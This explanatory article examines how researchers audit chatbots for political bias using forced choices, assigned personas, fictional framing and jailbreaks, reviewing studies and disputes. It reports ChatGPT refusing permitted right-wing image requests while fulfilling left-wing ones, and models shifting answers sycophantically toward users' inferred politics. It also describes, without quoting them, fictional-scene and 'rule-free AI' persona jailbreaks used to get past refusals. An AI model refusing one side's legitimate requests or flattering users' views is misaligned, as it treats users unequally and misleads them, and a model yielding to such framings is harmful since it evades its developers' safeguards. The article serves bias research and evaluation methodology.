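# Adversarial prompting as a way to audit political bias in chatbots

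## What political bias in a chatbot means and how adversarial prompts test for it

Political bias in a chatbot is a tendency to favor one political side, whether by voicing its opinions, helping its supporters more readily or describing issues in its terms. Researchers and developers audit chatbots for this bias by sending them many prompts and scoring the replies. Some auditors use adversarial prompts, which push the chatbot away from its usual behavior, for instance by forbidding it to stay neutral or telling it to play a partisan. Critics argue that these prompts create the bias they appear to reveal.

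The disagreement matters outside research because the US government now considers evidence of neutrality when it buys AI. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget office, tells federal agencies to get enough information from vendors to judge whether a language model is ideologically neutral. It lists bias test results among the things agencies may request.

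### One question, put four ways

Suppose an auditor wants to know how a chatbot handles immigration. She first asks, as any user might, whether the country should admit more immigrants. The chatbot sets out arguments about wages, public services and family ties, and declines to pick a side. She asks again, allowing only yes or no, and it answers yes. In a new conversation, she tells it to answer the question as a loyal voter for a party that wants lower immigration, and it answers no. Finally, in separate conversations, she makes mirrored requests for letters to a legislator, one urging more immigration and one urging less. The chatbot writes both, but the letter for more immigration fills a page, while the other is half as long and ends with a paragraph on what immigrants contribute.

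One chatbot could produce all of these responses in ten minutes, and a careless auditor could report it as neutral, pro-immigration, anti-immigration or unfair. The response to the plain question shows what a user who asked it would read. The forced "yes" shows which option the chatbot picks when it isn't allowed to stay neutral, a situation few users ever set up. The partisan's "no" mostly shows that the chatbot can follow an instruction to play a partisan. The two letters show a difference in treatment, which an auditor can see without deciding what the right level of immigration is.

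In practice, chatbots do sometimes respond differently to a plain question than to a forced choice. In 2023, after a widely reported paper had found that ChatGPT sided with Democrats, AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* reported the results of asking GPT-4 the same 62 questions directly. GPT-4 refused to give an opinion on 52 of them. When it was made to pick from multiple-choice options, it gave a direct response about 80 percent of the time.

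### Where a chatbot's political answers come from

A chatbot is built on a language model, a program that predicts text. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across huge collections of writing. It stores what it learns in its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. At this stage it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, gives the example of a model that is given a question about the capital of France and continues with a question about the capital of Germany. Developers fix this with instruction tuning, which is further training on prompts paired with good responses. They then train the model on human feedback. The model writes several answers to each prompt, people rank them, and the developer adjusts the model toward the kind of answer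 that ranked high.

Much of a chatbot's political behavior develops in these later stages. Somebody has to decide whether a good answer about abortion takes a side, lays out arguments or declines, and the people ranking answers apply those rules along with their own judgment. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists some traits the company rewards when training Claude, including answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. This training therefore shapes both the opinions a model states and its refusals, the replies in which it declines to answer or take a side.

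Some evidence suggests that this training also moves opinions to the left. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared older open models before and after instruction tuning and found the untuned versions near the political center and the tuned ones to the left of it. The results for the untuned versions are shaky because those models often gave poor answers and could land on the left or the right depending on how the researchers introduced the question.

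The developer then builds a product around the model. The model may receive instructions on how to treat political topics in a system prompt, which comes before the user's first message, and separate filters may block a request or change a reply. Auditors often bypass these additions by sending their prompts through the API, an interface for programmers that by default leaves out the consumer app's system prompt.

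Results obtained through the API may not match what users see in the chat app. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts through the API and the chat interface to seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and neither adding publicly circulated copies of the system prompts nor changing the API's settings reliably closed the gap. None of the nine benchmarks measured political slant, so the gap there could be smaller or larger. Some behaviors differ far more. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the chat app as through the API. With ChatGPT-5, the overall difference between the app and the API was much smaller and in the opposite direction, so no standard correction would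 work.

Chance also affects a chatbot's answers. The model computes probabilities for the possible next tokens, and the software usually draws one at random, so the same question can produce different replies. Auditors handle this by asking repeatedly and averaging the results. Wording is the harder problem, because repeating a badly worded question doesn't correct for its wording. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) studied a popular online quiz that places people on an economic and a social axis. They found that changing the settings that control how a model generates answers barely moved the scores, while rephrasing the prompt could move them significantly.

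### Three meanings of political bias

Most of the research concerns the opinions a model states. Faulborn and colleagues count these as bias only if they lean consistently, so their formula compares the model's responses to left-wing and right-wing statements. For each side, they subtract the share of statements the model disagrees with from the share it agrees with. They then subtract the left figure from the right one and halve the result, which gives a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A model that agrees with 80 percent of left-wing statements and 30 percent of right-wing ones, and disagrees with the rest, scores (−0.4 − 0.6) / 2 = −0.5. A model that agrees with 80 percent of both scores zero because its responses favor neither side.

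Forced-choice questions measure a chatbot's stated opinions and very little else, and even those results depend on what the auditor asks about. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave models a Swiss policy questionnaire and found them generally closest to left-wing parties. But when he had leading models vote yes or no on 48 real Swiss referenda, they agreed most with center and center-right parties.

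A chatbot that never states an opinion can still help one side more than the other or refuse one side's requests more often. Detecting this bias requires comparing replies, so Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of opposed requests and scores whether the model helped equally with both, whether it volunteered counterarguments and whether it refused. Equal help and refusal need separate scores because models with similar refusal rates can differ in even-handedness. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 refused at similar rates, 8 and 10 percent, but Gemini scored 91 percent for even-handedness and Grok scored 53 percent.

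Unequal treatment can also depend on who is asking. In Timoneda's test, scripted users revealed their politics in small talk and then asked about abortion. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position 35 percent of the time with strongly conservative users and almost never with anyone else. A forced-choice format would have hidden that pattern because it is designed to prevent refusals.

An open-ended answer can also be slanted without stating an opinion or refusing the question. The slant lies in which arguments come first, which facts are left out and whose vocabulary the reply adopts. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five forms of bias, three of which are kinds of slant: covering one side more fully, amplifying the user's political stance, and dismissing the user's viewpoint. The other two are expressing personal opinions and refusing political questions without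 good reason. Plain questions can test for slant, and so can mirrored requests that call for a full written answer, since a one-word reply leaves nothing to examine.

Measuring slant also requires a grader, the person or model that scores the answers, and graders have their own standards. OpenAI used one of its own models. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) recruited 7,434 Americans, who rated answers without knowing which model had written them. The ordinary answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama received more approval on average from people on the liberal side of an issue than from people on the conservative side, but Grok's did not. Approval is an indirect measure of slant, since people may dislike a fair answer, but it comes from the people a chatbot is supposed to be fair to.

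A chatbot playing an assigned persona can state opinions, refuse requests and write slanted essays, but it is difficult to decide whether to attribute these to the chatbot or to the persona.

### Adversarial prompts from mild to strong

Adversarial prompts differ in how far they depart from the way people normally use a chatbot. From weakest to strongest:

1. Charged wording puts an ordinary question in loaded or angry terms.
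2. A forced choice allows only listed answers and forbids hedging.
3. An assigned persona is a character that the prompt tells the model to play, such as a partisan voter or an AI without rules.
4. Fictional framing places the request inside a story or script, so that any opinion nominally belongs to the fiction.
5. A jailbreak gets the model to do what its developer trained it to decline.

The mildest adversarial prompts resemble everyday use. Stray and colleagues took their prompts from real Reddit posts, lightly edited, some of which were heated. Answers to the charged prompts got lower approval than answers to neutral ones on the same issues. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political angles, and found its models near-objective on neutral or slightly slanted wording and moderately biased on charged wording. Strongly charged liberal prompts had the largest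 effect. Hardly anyone writes a jailbreak by accident, but some users do write angry prompts, so these findings apply to real conversations, if not typical ones.

A prompt's place in this order does not predict how much it will change the answers. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) took 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most and added one mild sentence identifying the asker as a conservative Republican. Across six models, the share of questions with answers closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' fell by 28 to 62 percentage points.

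That sentence describes the user, though it can easily be mistaken for a persona, which would give the model a part to play. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) separates the two, using one set of prompts to assign the model an identity and another to describe the user. A model that shifts toward the user's politics is showing sycophancy, the tendency to mirror the beliefs of whoever is asking. Because real users often reveal their politics, this shift is part of how the model treats the public.

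### What an audit can claim

In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models, where a score has construct validity to the extent that it supports claims about its target. Only 53 percent of the 445 benchmarks reviewed in the paper came with any evidence about their construct validity. The standard view in testing, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) traces to the psychologist Samuel Messick, is that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a score, not to the test itself. Whether forced choices are valid therefore depends on the claim they are used to support, and in political audits there are three possible claims.

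An audit of default behavior, meaning what the deployed chatbot does when ordinary users ask ordinary questions, needs realistic questions, preferably put to the consumer app, and an estimate of how often people ask them. OpenAI has the traffic data and estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Because that percentage includes replies on every subject, it reveals little about the replies to political questions. Averages can also mislead. Timoneda points out that a chatbot can average 5 on a 0–10 abortion scale by refusing everyone, by giving everyone a balanced answer, or by telling liberals and conservatives what they each want to hear.

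A different audit may be meant only to show that a user can make the model say something. One clear success proves this, and strong adversarial prompts are the right tool. If the worry is that somebody could use a chatbot to mass-produce partisan abuse, it hardly matters that the prompt was unnatural.

The most ambitious claim is that the model has a disposition, a stable tendency to favor one side across many differently worded prompts. The apparent tendency may instead be an artifact, a result that changes or vanishes when the auditor changes something irrelevant, such as the order of the options. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave eight models the Political Compass Test in 300 configurations each, varying language, phrasing, answer format and other factors. Most of the models leaned left and libertarian on average, which is some evidence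 of a disposition, but instruction phrasing, language and answer format each significantly affected the coordinates. A score near the center was also ambiguous, because in their design a model that guesses at random scores there too.

When a chatbot playing an invented partisan says "no" to more immigration, its answer is good evidence of what a user can make it say, but almost no evidence of what it tells users by default. Researchers disagree about what the answer shows about the chatbot's disposition. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) treats persona prompts as a way to reveal "latent" biases, but acknowledges that these might not appear in open-ended dialogue. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) argues instead that ideology measured through prompts is better understood as a product of the interaction than as a fixed property of the model.

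## Why some researchers use adversarial prompts

Some researchers use adversarial prompts because chatbots are trained to decline political questions or present both sides. After enough of this training, a chatbot gives the trained reply to a polite question about abortion. An auditor who scores that reply as neutral has measured the effect of the training, and could miss a political lean in the summaries, letters and essays the same chatbot writes. Such a lean could come from the model's training text or from the people who ranked its answers.

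Some researchers also use adversarial prompts because an auditor can't compare the opinions of models that won't give any. In *Unpacking Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024), one of Meta's Llama models gave a usable answer to survey questions only 49 percent of the time.

The case for adversarial prompts assumes that training changed how a model responds to political questions without changing whatever slants its other answers. This is plausible, because a developer can train a model to refuse recognizably political questions but can't list every request in which slant might matter. The assumption could also be false, because the same training may have removed the slant from other answers, or the model may never have had a single underlying slant. It would help to test whether slant appears in the model's responses to requests it doesn't refuse, and whether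 answers obtained with adversarial prompts agree with answers given without them.

### Refusals that fell on one side

Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) looked for slant in quiz answers, short essays and images from GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*. In PsyPost's *Scientists reveal ChatGPT’s left-wing bias and how to jailbreak it*, Motoki recalls that people were reporting political bias based on a single interaction. He had already published a much-disputed paper on the older GPT-3.5.

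The quiz came from the Pew Research Center, a polling organization that had asked a representative sample of Americans the same questions. The researchers told GPT-4 to answer as an average American, as a left-wing American and as a right-wing American, and ran the quiz 200 times for each persona with the questions in random order. The repetition was necessary because on some questions the running average swung from one side to the other before it settled, usually after about 100 runs.

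They then compared GPT-4's average American with the real one. For each of 19 questions, they took the mean answer of left-wing Americans, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and measured how much other answers rose with it. Where the left-wing mean was 0.10 higher, the real public's mean was about 0.045 higher and that of GPT-4's average American about 0.075 higher. GPT-4 therefore portrayed the public as closer to the left than it is. But 19 questions is a small sample, and a rough calculation that treats the two slopes as independent puts the gap between them at 1.7 standard errors, a little short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

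The quiz result also doesn't fit the argument about hidden opinions well. The prompt asked what a hypothetical person would choose and said that the choices wouldn't count as ChatGPT's own. The researchers found that ChatGPT was wrong about the American public, which matters to anyone who asks a chatbot what Americans think. Treating that error as GPT-4's own political lean requires a further assumption about personas.

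The essays come closer to ordinary use. On each theme, GPT-4 wrote 20 one-paragraph opinion essays from a general perspective, 20 from a left-wing one and 20 from a right-wing one. A separate language model scored how closely each general essay matched each partisan essay in meaning, giving 400 comparisons per side for each theme. The general essays were closer to the left-wing essays on 13 themes and to the right-wing essays on four, with two ties. They leaned left most clearly on the size of government and on offensive speech, and right on American military supremacy. On four of the 19 themes, the difference between the two sides' scores was not statistically significant.

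GPT-4 wrote these essays when asked, so they are decent evidence that slant can appear without a jailbreak. But the instructions required it to defend a point of view, which ruled out the balanced overview it might otherwise have written. This makes the test similar to a forced-choice question, except that the answer is a paragraph instead of a checkbox.

For the images, Motoki and colleagues asked ChatGPT to illustrate each theme from the same three perspectives. ChatGPT wrote a description and passed it to DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image generator. GPT-4 then rated how similar the general image was to each partisan one on a scale from 0 to 100, and the left-wing images scored about 24 points higher on average. Google Gemini's ratings, based on the written descriptions, gave a gap of about 26 points, so the result doesn't depend on using an OpenAI model to rate OpenAI's output. On the size of government,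 the general and left-wing images were colorful scenes of a government in harmony with its people, while the right-wing image was a somber black-and-white picture of a state that kept its population poor. But there was only one image for each perspective on each theme, so some of those differences could be due to chance.

ChatGPT refused to draw the right-wing image for three themes (racial and ethnic equality, racial disparities, and the acceptance of transgender people) on the grounds that such an image could spread stereotypes, misinformation or bias. It refused no left-wing image. When the researchers asked for a "moderate" right-wing perspective, it complied. They then put each original request inside a short fictional scene, and ChatGPT produced all three images.

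The paper concludes from this that the refusals were unequal and that they were unwarranted, and these conclusions need different evidence. Anyone can check the first by making the plain requests and counting the refusals, without a jailbreak. Counting can't establish the second, because a developer could defend the difference if right-wing images on those themes would have been degrading and left-wing ones would not. Judging that defense requires looking at the images, which ChatGPT had declined to make when asked plainly.

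This is the best use of a jailbreak in the paper, because the researchers had a specific question they could answer only by examining the withheld material. They found nothing in the images or the accompanying text that could justify a refusal. A press release from the University of East Anglia, where Motoki works, quotes the same judgment, that the images showed no apparent disinformation or harmful content.

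The evidence is weaker than that judgment suggests. Only the researchers assessed the images, and they had one for each theme. For the theme of racial disparities, ChatGPT's description contrasted industrious people with others who depended on government aid, which some viewers would call a stereotype. The images also can't be compared with the ones ChatGPT declined to make, since those never existed. The fictional scene was a new request, and ChatGPT may have responded with milder content. The test shows that an acceptable right-wing image was possible on each theme, which makes a blanket refusal look excessive, but it doesn't show what the plain request would have produced.

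### A jailbreak held in reserve

If a jailbreak only reveals answers that a model normally withholds, those answers should resemble the ones the model gives without a jailbreak. Yang and colleagues tried to check this on 43 models from the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East. They used 32 questions from two American surveys, covering four highly polarized topics, such as abortion and the presidential race, and four less polarized ones, such as climate change and foreign policy.

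Each model first got a plain multiple-choice question. If its reply contained no usable answer, the researchers asked again with a jailbreak, and if that also failed they recorded nothing. They did this ten times for every question and shuffled the options, because models tend to favor certain positions in a list.

On the polarized topics, a pro-Democratic answer scored 1, a neutral one 0 and a pro-Republican one −1, and a model's score was the average of its usable answers. If, in ten runs, a model picks the Democrat six times, the Republican once and "no difference" once, and refuses twice, its score is (6 − 1) / 8, or about 0.63. Leaving out the two refusals distorts the score unless the missing answers would have resembled the rest. A 2025 revision of the paper also weights the score by how consistent a model's answers are.

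Among models with usable answers about the 2024 presidential vote, 76 percent chose the Democratic candidate more often and 15 percent the Republican. Two Google models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small Gemma 2 model, picked Donald Trump every time, although other models from the same families favored the Democratic candidate. The procedure therefore doesn't push every model in the same direction.

The jailbreak's contribution is less clear. In the 2024 version of the paper, it raised response rates a good deal. The Llama model went from 49 percent with the plain question to 94 percent with the jailbreak, though ERNIE, a Chinese model, only went from 67 to 68 percent. In the 2025 revision, the mean response rate was 66 percent, with no reliable difference between the two kinds of prompt. The jailbreak could still make a large difference for a few of the 43 models, but if models overall respond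 to the plain question about as often, there is much less reason to use it.

The other check concerned the content of the answers. In the 2024 version, Yang and colleagues listed every model's average score on every topic, which made 344 numbers for each procedure, and calculated the cosine similarity between the lists. This statistic multiplies two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two lists:

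cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Lists in the same proportions score 1, and exact opposites score −1. The combined procedure, which used the jailbreak as a fallback, scored 0.98 against the plain questions alone and 0.91 against the jailbreak alone. In the revision, most models also scored above 0.9. The researchers conclude that the jailbreak barely changed the answers.

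The 0.98 is high partly because the combined procedure keeps the plain answer wherever there is one. Even the 0.91 is weaker evidence than it looks, because cosine similarity is high almost regardless of the answers when every score is positive. For example, suppose a model answers three questions on a five-point scale with (4, 3, 3) under one prompt and (3, 4, 3) under another. Its answers to the first two questions have swapped, yet the similarity is 33/34, or 0.97.

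That example doesn't apply directly to the polarized topics, where switching sides turns a positive score negative and lowers the similarity. But most of the less polarized questions use positive scales running up to 5, and their larger scores outweigh the partisan ones. For example, a model might average 0.5 on all four polarized topics with the plain questions and −0.5 with the jailbreak, while scoring 3 on each of the other four topics both times. It would have switched parties on all four polarized topics, yet the similarity would still be 35/37, or about 0.95. The paper calls its lists "normalized" without specifying how. If the researchers first rescaled every score to run from 0 to 1, the same reversal would give about 0.87, which is lower but still not alarming.

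The jailbreak may not have changed the answers, but a similarity above 0.9 can't rule out that it did. A simpler and more informative measure would be how often a model changed sides on polarized questions that it answered both with and without the jailbreak. That would still leave out the questions a model answered only under the jailbreak, which are the ones the jailbreak was meant to get answered.

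Yang and colleagues avoided partisan personas because they didn't want to confuse a character's views with the model's. But the jailbreak they adapted belongs to a well-known family that has the model play an AI free of its usual rules, which is also a character. They acknowledge that they didn't study how a model's own bias interacts with bias from role-playing prompts, and they leave open whether the two add up or cancel out.

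### Inferring a position without asking for it

An auditor can accept that developers have trained models not to reveal their political positions and still choose not to jailbreak them. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2024) do this with *PRISM* ("preference revelation through indirect stimulus methodology"). Like users of jailbreaks, they start from the complaint that models now hide or refuse to disclose their positions, but they ask the model to write a short essay about a proposition. A grader then judges whether the essay supports the proposition, opposes it or stays neutral. When the propositions come from the Political Compass Test, these judgments can stand in for the model's own answers and place it on the test's two axes.

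Azzopardi and Moshfeghi tested 21 models from seven companies and found that by default the models were economically left and socially liberal, though some were more neutral than others. The researchers also assigned roles to the models to map the range of positions each would take, and kept those results separate from the default ones.

Unlike a forced-choice question, an essay prompt lets a model set out both sides and be graded as neutral. People also ask chatbots for essays, so slanted essays make the product slanted, whether or not the model has an underlying opinion. The weakness is that the grader may mistake an accurate summary of lopsided evidence for advocacy.

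Rozado (2025) uses another way to avoid asking for a stance. One of the four methods he combines in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* compares AI-generated text with the language of Republican and Democratic members of Congress. Economists had earlier used the same idea on newspapers, since a newspaper that keeps choosing one party's phrases probably leans toward that party. Rozado goes beyond political orientation tests because, he argues, their restricted answer formats don't reflect how people use AI, and the tests may be badly calibrated.

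These indirect methods address the worry that a chatbot's hidden political lean shapes its answers to other questions, because they examine those answers. A political opinion drawn out by a jailbreak can't show whether this happens and is at most a reason to check.

### One forced choice and two opposite results

In October 2026, two weeks before the US midterm elections, a research team called Convovo asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's company xAI, whom to vote for. The prompt named a race, demanded a single candidate and forbade hedging. It didn't list the candidates, so the models had to search the web for them. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report based on Convovo's published data, gives the figures for the main sample of 479 races. Convovo asked each model about each race three times.

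Among answers that chose a Democrat or a Republican, GPT picked the Democrat 97 percent of the time and Grok picked the Republican 92 percent of the time. Across all 1,437 answers from each model, those shares were 75 percent for GPT and 66 percent for Grok. According to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026), Convovo also ran 30 races with web search switched off, and the two models behaved very differently in those races.

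| Test | Model | Democrat | Republican | Other | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With search, 1,437 answers | GPT-6.1 Sol | 1,082 | 29 | 13 | 313 |
| With search, 1,437 answers | Grok 4.7 | 86 | 952 | 24 | 375 |
| Without search, 30 races | GPT-6.1 Sol | 24 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Without search, 30 races | Grok 4.7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 27 |

In the Convovo result, both models got the same wording about the same races but took opposite sides. The wording alone therefore can't explain the direction of the lean, so something must differ between the two systems. This is evidence against the simplest version of a common suspicion about forced choices, that the format itself produces the lean, for example because models give the same stock answer when they can't hedge.

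A forced choice records only which candidate the model picks, not how strong its preference is. A model with a slight preference for one party and a model with a strong one could both pick that party's candidate in nearly every race. The 97 percent figure therefore measures how often GPT favors Democrats when it has to choose, but not how much it would slant a summary of the same race.

The test also doesn't show where the difference comes from. Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who worked on it, thinks that GPT's choice is largely fixed in its weights, while Grok's depends on what it searches for and finds. The results without search fit his view. GPT kept picking Democrats, while Grok mostly stopped choosing, and its three remaining picks were all Democrats. In a larger run, Convovo turned search off and supplied the candidates' names and parties. Grok refused all three times in 441 of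 the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. Because that run changed two things at once, it can't isolate the effect of search, but it confirms that Grok's Republican picks were far from automatic.

Begeek reports that Grok drew on a conservative Christian voter guide in 39 percent of its answers and on the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23 percent, while GPT relied mostly on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. GPT more often looked up candidates' positions on health care and abortion, and Grok more often looked up their positions on immigration, taxes, energy and crime. Sometimes GPT searched mainly for the Democrat and skipped the Republican.

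Even when search results influence an answer, the model is partly responsible, since it writes the queries and decides which pages to rely on. Hidden instructions may also affect the answer. Every request to Grok carried about 1,240 tokens of extra input that the researchers had not written and could neither see nor remove. The Grok results therefore apply to the whole system as xAI configured it and are weak evidence of what its underlying model would do alone.

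OpenAI told TechCrunch, a technology news site, that the test didn't reflect what people experience in ChatGPT because it used the developer interface rather than the app. OpenAI said it designs the app to be objective by default. Convovo's own records support part of this objection. By 林's account, the ChatGPT and Grok apps both refused the same question. Parikh replies that simple prompts got him past the apps' safeguards and produced similar recommendations.

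*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by the Algorithms+Elections Project, provides better evidence on the app. In the last days before the midterms, 160 American ChatGPT users put a fixed set of election questions to their own accounts. Only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. OpenAI is therefore right about default behavior, and the Convovo figures would badly mislead anyone who took them to describe what ChatGPT tells voters. OpenAI's reply is less reassuring for companies that build voter guides or news tools on the developer interface, since their users may well encounter the behavior found there.

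The same audit also partly supports the case for adversarial prompts. ChatGPT almost never endorsed anyone, but its answers still varied in slant, mainly through what they emphasized, much as defenders of adversarial prompts would expect. With the app's memory of past conversations switched on, the answers moved about a tenth of a standard deviation toward the user's own party. However, this small shift followed the user rather than reflecting a fixed lean in the model, and the Algorithms+Elections Project found it with ordinary questions.

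### The bogus pipeline

Psychologists faced a similar problem with people, who tend to give respectable answers about race, sex or drinking regardless of what they think. In 1971 Edward Jones and Harold Sigall proposed a remedy they called the bogus pipeline. The experimenter attaches participants to an impressive but fake machine and tells them it measures their true attitudes from tiny muscle movements. Participants who believe this expect to be caught if they lie, so they have a reason to be candid.

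In an early experiment, Sigall and Richard Page asked white American students to rate how well various traits described Black Americans. Students attached to the machine gave less favorable ratings than students who answered without it. Neal Roese and David Jamieson reviewed two decades of such studies in 1993 and found that, overall, the method shifted answers away from socially desirable ones.

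Jailbreaking a chatbot resembles the bogus pipeline, a technique in which psychologists convince people that a machine can detect their true attitudes. In both cases, the researcher suspects that trained politeness hides the real answer, uses deception to get around it, and treats the less polite reply as the truer one. Anyone who accepts the bogus pipeline might ask why the same method should be illegitimate with a chatbot.

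Psychologists were able to check the bogus pipeline, a fake lie detector, against known facts. In a 1978 experiment by Barbara Quigley-Fernandez and James Tedeschi, an accomplice secretly told participants about a test they were about to take, so the experimenters knew who had something to confess. More of those participants confessed when they were attached to the machine. A comparable test for chatbots would be to give a model a known political lean, train it to refuse political questions, and see whether a jailbreak recovers the lean or produces something else. Neither Motoki and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues had a known answer to compare their results with.

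The comparison with the bogus pipeline also fails because many jailbreaks, and all persona prompts, change who is supposed to be speaking. A student attached to the machine is asked the same question and still answers as herself. Only her belief about what will happen if she lies has changed. If Jones and Sigall had told their participants to answer as a rude character, they would have collected plenty of rude answers, but nobody would have thought those answers reflected the participants' own views.

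## Why others say the prompt produces the answer

Critics of adversarial prompts argue that if a model really has a political lean, an auditor should still find it after changing any detail of the prompt that has no political meaning. If reversing the order of two party names makes a chatbot's answers favor Republicans instead of Democrats, the audit has measured the effect of name order.

When a prompt forces an answer, a model that would otherwise stay neutral has to pick one of the listed options. Its choice could come from a political tendency, but it could also come from a habit of agreeing with statements or picking the first item on a list. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) argue in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that if a model takes sides only when forced, the side it takes is poor grounds for any conclusion about the model.

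The objection is stronger when rewording the prompt changes the result more. If a score shifts from far left to slightly left, the measured size of the lean is unreliable, but the chatbot still leans left. If the score reverses, there is no consistent lean to explain. Critics have found both kinds of change.

### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

The best-known reversal concerns *More human than human* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues, 2023), which made headlines around the world. The paper, published two years before the same researchers' GPT-4 study, reported that ChatGPT favored the Democrats in the United States, Lula in Brazil and Labour in Britain. The researchers gave ChatGPT the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, which offers four degrees of agreement and no neutral option, and had it answer as itself, as an average Democrat and as an average Republican. They collected 100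 rounds of answers, shuffling the propositions each time, and correlated the model's own average answers with those of each persona.

The model's own answers had a correlation of 0.96 with the Democrat persona's answers and −0.12 with the Republican persona's. With a "radical" Republican persona, the correlation was −0.86. The researchers also ran a placebo test with 62 politically neutral questions. The model's own answers to these should match both personas' equally well, and they did.

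Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who write AI Snake Oil, tried to reproduce the result and couldn't. In a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *Claims About ChatGPT's Supposed Liberal Bias Are Wildly Overstated*, Narayanan listed four flaws and called each one fatal on its own, though they aren't equally serious.

One complaint was that the paper had tested text-davinci-003, an older model that ChatGPT didn't use. Motoki and colleagues had reasoned that it belonged to the GPT-3.5 series, on which OpenAI said ChatGPT was based. But the two could differ in how they handled political questions, since developers train chat products to decline them. When Narayanan and Kapoor asked plainly, GPT-4 declined most of the questions, but GPT-3.5, which most people were using because it was free, declined only 33 of the 62 and gave a direct opinion on 24. So ChatGPT did voice political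 opinions when asked plainly, and Narayanan and Kapoor thought its behavior fell well short of what a chatbot should do.

Narayanan and Kapoor also objected to the format. The paper's prompt supplied dozens of propositions at once and asked for the replies as rows of labels. It was stricter than the multiple-choice version they had tried, and the model never refused it. They guess that OpenAI trains its models to follow such formatting instructions closely, because a request for a fixed format usually comes from another program that would break without it. If so, the model answered because the prompt looked like a request from software. The prompt's length also caused trouble, with strong evidence that the model eventually lost track of the task and answered every question the same way.

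The order of the parties undermined the result most. Each row contained the proposition, the model's own choice, the Democrat's choice and the Republican's choice, in that order. Colin Fraser, another critic, swapped the parties and found that the model's own choices now mostly matched the Republican's. Birchtree's *Figuring out how to report on the fundamental chaos of LLMs* quotes his estimate that ChatGPT agreed with whichever party came first 81 percent of the time. This may be because a language model writes its reply from left to right and, after writing its own choice, tends to repeat it in the next column.

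Shuffling the propositions couldn't have exposed this problem, because the parties stayed in the same order. Neither could the placebo test, since both personas were expected to agree with the model. The results for Brazil and Britain would have the same error if those prompts also named the left-wing side first.

Fraser ran his tests in ChatGPT itself and, with the original order, found the same Democratic lean as the paper. The complaint that Motoki and colleagues used an older model therefore matters less than it first seemed to, because ChatGPT would have given them the same main result with the same flaw.

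Motoki and colleagues' 2025 study is the closest they have come to a reply. They switched to GPT-4, which deals with the complaint about the model. They also used survey answers from real Americans in place of the answers the model had generated for a Democrat in the 2023 paper, but the quiz still forced the model to choose an answer.

Some of the coverage then overcorrected. TechSpot added "Correction: it doesn't" to the end of its headline *Study reveals left-wing bias in ChatGPT's responses*. Fraser's reversal shows that the paper's method couldn't detect a political bias, which leaves open whether ChatGPT had one. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote more cautiously that ChatGPT might well express liberal views to users, but that the paper offered little evidence of it.

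### One quiz, many ways of asking

Röttger and colleagues looked at whether the problem extended beyond one paper and found 12 studies that had given the Political Compass Test to language models. Ten had used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four options, and only three had gone beyond repeating the test to check whether the results held up. One study described forcing an answer as giving the model "the freedom to manifest its inherent biases".

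The researchers then gave the test to ten models with randomness turned off. They first showed the options without insisting that the model choose one. Three of the four GPT models never made a valid choice, and the fourth made one. Llama 2 models chose an option 6.5 to 45.2 percent of the time, depending on their size. A version of Mistral 7B chose an option most often, but it still failed to do so on about a quarter of the propositions.

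Few of these invalid answers were strictly refusals. In a sample of 100, 95 included a statement that the model couldn't express an opinion, 63 gave arguments for both sides, and only six refused to provide any answer. However, 22 gave arguments for one side. Those 22 answers, found without a forced choice, are a reason to doubt that models are neutral unless forced to take a side.

The models then received four increasingly forceful instructions to choose an answer. The strongest included a made-up warning that the user would suffer terrible consequences if the model didn't choose. GPT-3.5 chose at least 80.6 percent of the time. Llama 2 followed the plain instructions but stopped answering once the prompt mentioned consequences. GPT-4 almost never chose under any of the four, although Narayanan and Kapoor had usually got direct answers from it a few months earlier when they gave it multiple-choice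 options. Even GPT-4's willingness to take sides therefore varies with the method used to force a choice.

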